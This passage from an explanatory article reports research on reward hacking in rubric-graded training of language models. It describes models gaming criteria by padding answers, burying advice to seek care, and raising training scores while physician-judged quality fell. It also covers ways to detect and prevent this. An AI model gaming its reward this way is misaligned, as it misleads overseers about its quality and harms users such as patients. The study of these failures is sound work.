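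Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so it didn't show that the model had stopped improving. The researchers found they could detect this without the panel by comparing the model's ordinary answers with those it gave when it could see the rubric. The two sets of answers became more alike while the model was really improving, and stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked.

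*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also has a second, stronger judge grade the same answers during training. It looks for a growing gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap. Its remedy is to leave out some criteria at random during training, similar to the lottery Manheim suggested for employees.

### Qualities that no criterion named

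A stronger judge can't protect a quality that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model they had trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
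|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something or for being verifiably true. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might be misleading or irrelevant. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they trained each model only once.

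Brevity and relevance suffered mostly from neglect, because almost nothing rewarded them. The extra material often did meet the criteria. Conciseness and completeness trade off because each added fact makes an answer longer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger loss, this time on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These covered whether an answer got the main decision right for that patient and stated it clearly. After training on a weighted sum, the model's score on the ordinary HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for it, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

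The researchers identified the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. Manheim had recommended imagining how people will game a metric before adopting it, and developers of language models can first try gaming it themselves.

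The model therefore gamed the criteria as well as neglecting what they left out. Mentioning a disease by name earns points without improving the answer, whereas correct but unrequested advice has some value but hides the main point. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming things rarely earned points. Science answers still got worse on the held-out criteria, by 11 points compared with 29 in medicine, because the model could earn more points by adding real material. In creative and other writing, the score on held-out criteria rose by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

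Much of this evidence relies on models judging other models' answers. Two judges comparing answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while the other judge preferred it in 90%. The medical result is more convincing because physicians chose the held-out criteria, though a model still did the grading.

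### Adding up the same criteria differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* largely blames the weighted sum of criteria, which lets a model offset a missed emergency with three easy reminders. It proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only if an answer meets all of them. The new diabetes indicator for English GPs, which requires all eight checks, uses the same idea.

Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria. When emergency care is needed, the model recommends it 20% of the time and mentions fluids 90% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising either rate by 10 percentage points adds 5 points to the expected reward. If the model is rewarded only for meeting both criteria, and it meets them independently, the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. A 10-point rise then adds only 2 points for fluids but 9 for emergency care. Requiring both criteria therefore gives the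 model more reward for improving on the one it meets less often.

The table shows how the medical model did under different rewards.

| Training reward | Ordinary criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
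| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also name serious failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score did about as well as the rewritten groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall score beat the weighted sum.

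Every trained model in the table still did much worse than the original on the physicians' criteria. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material still raises the score. Training would have had to stop very early to prevent the loss. In a repeat of the training with a weighted sum, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the loss only when it was so strong that the model learned little.

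The highest score on the physicians' criteria, 66.3, came from a model that the researchers trained without a reward, by having it imitate example answers published with the rubrics. It also did about as well on the ordinary criteria as the best of the other models. But the larger of the two models they trained this way lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the same model gained 7 when they trained it on the weighted sum.
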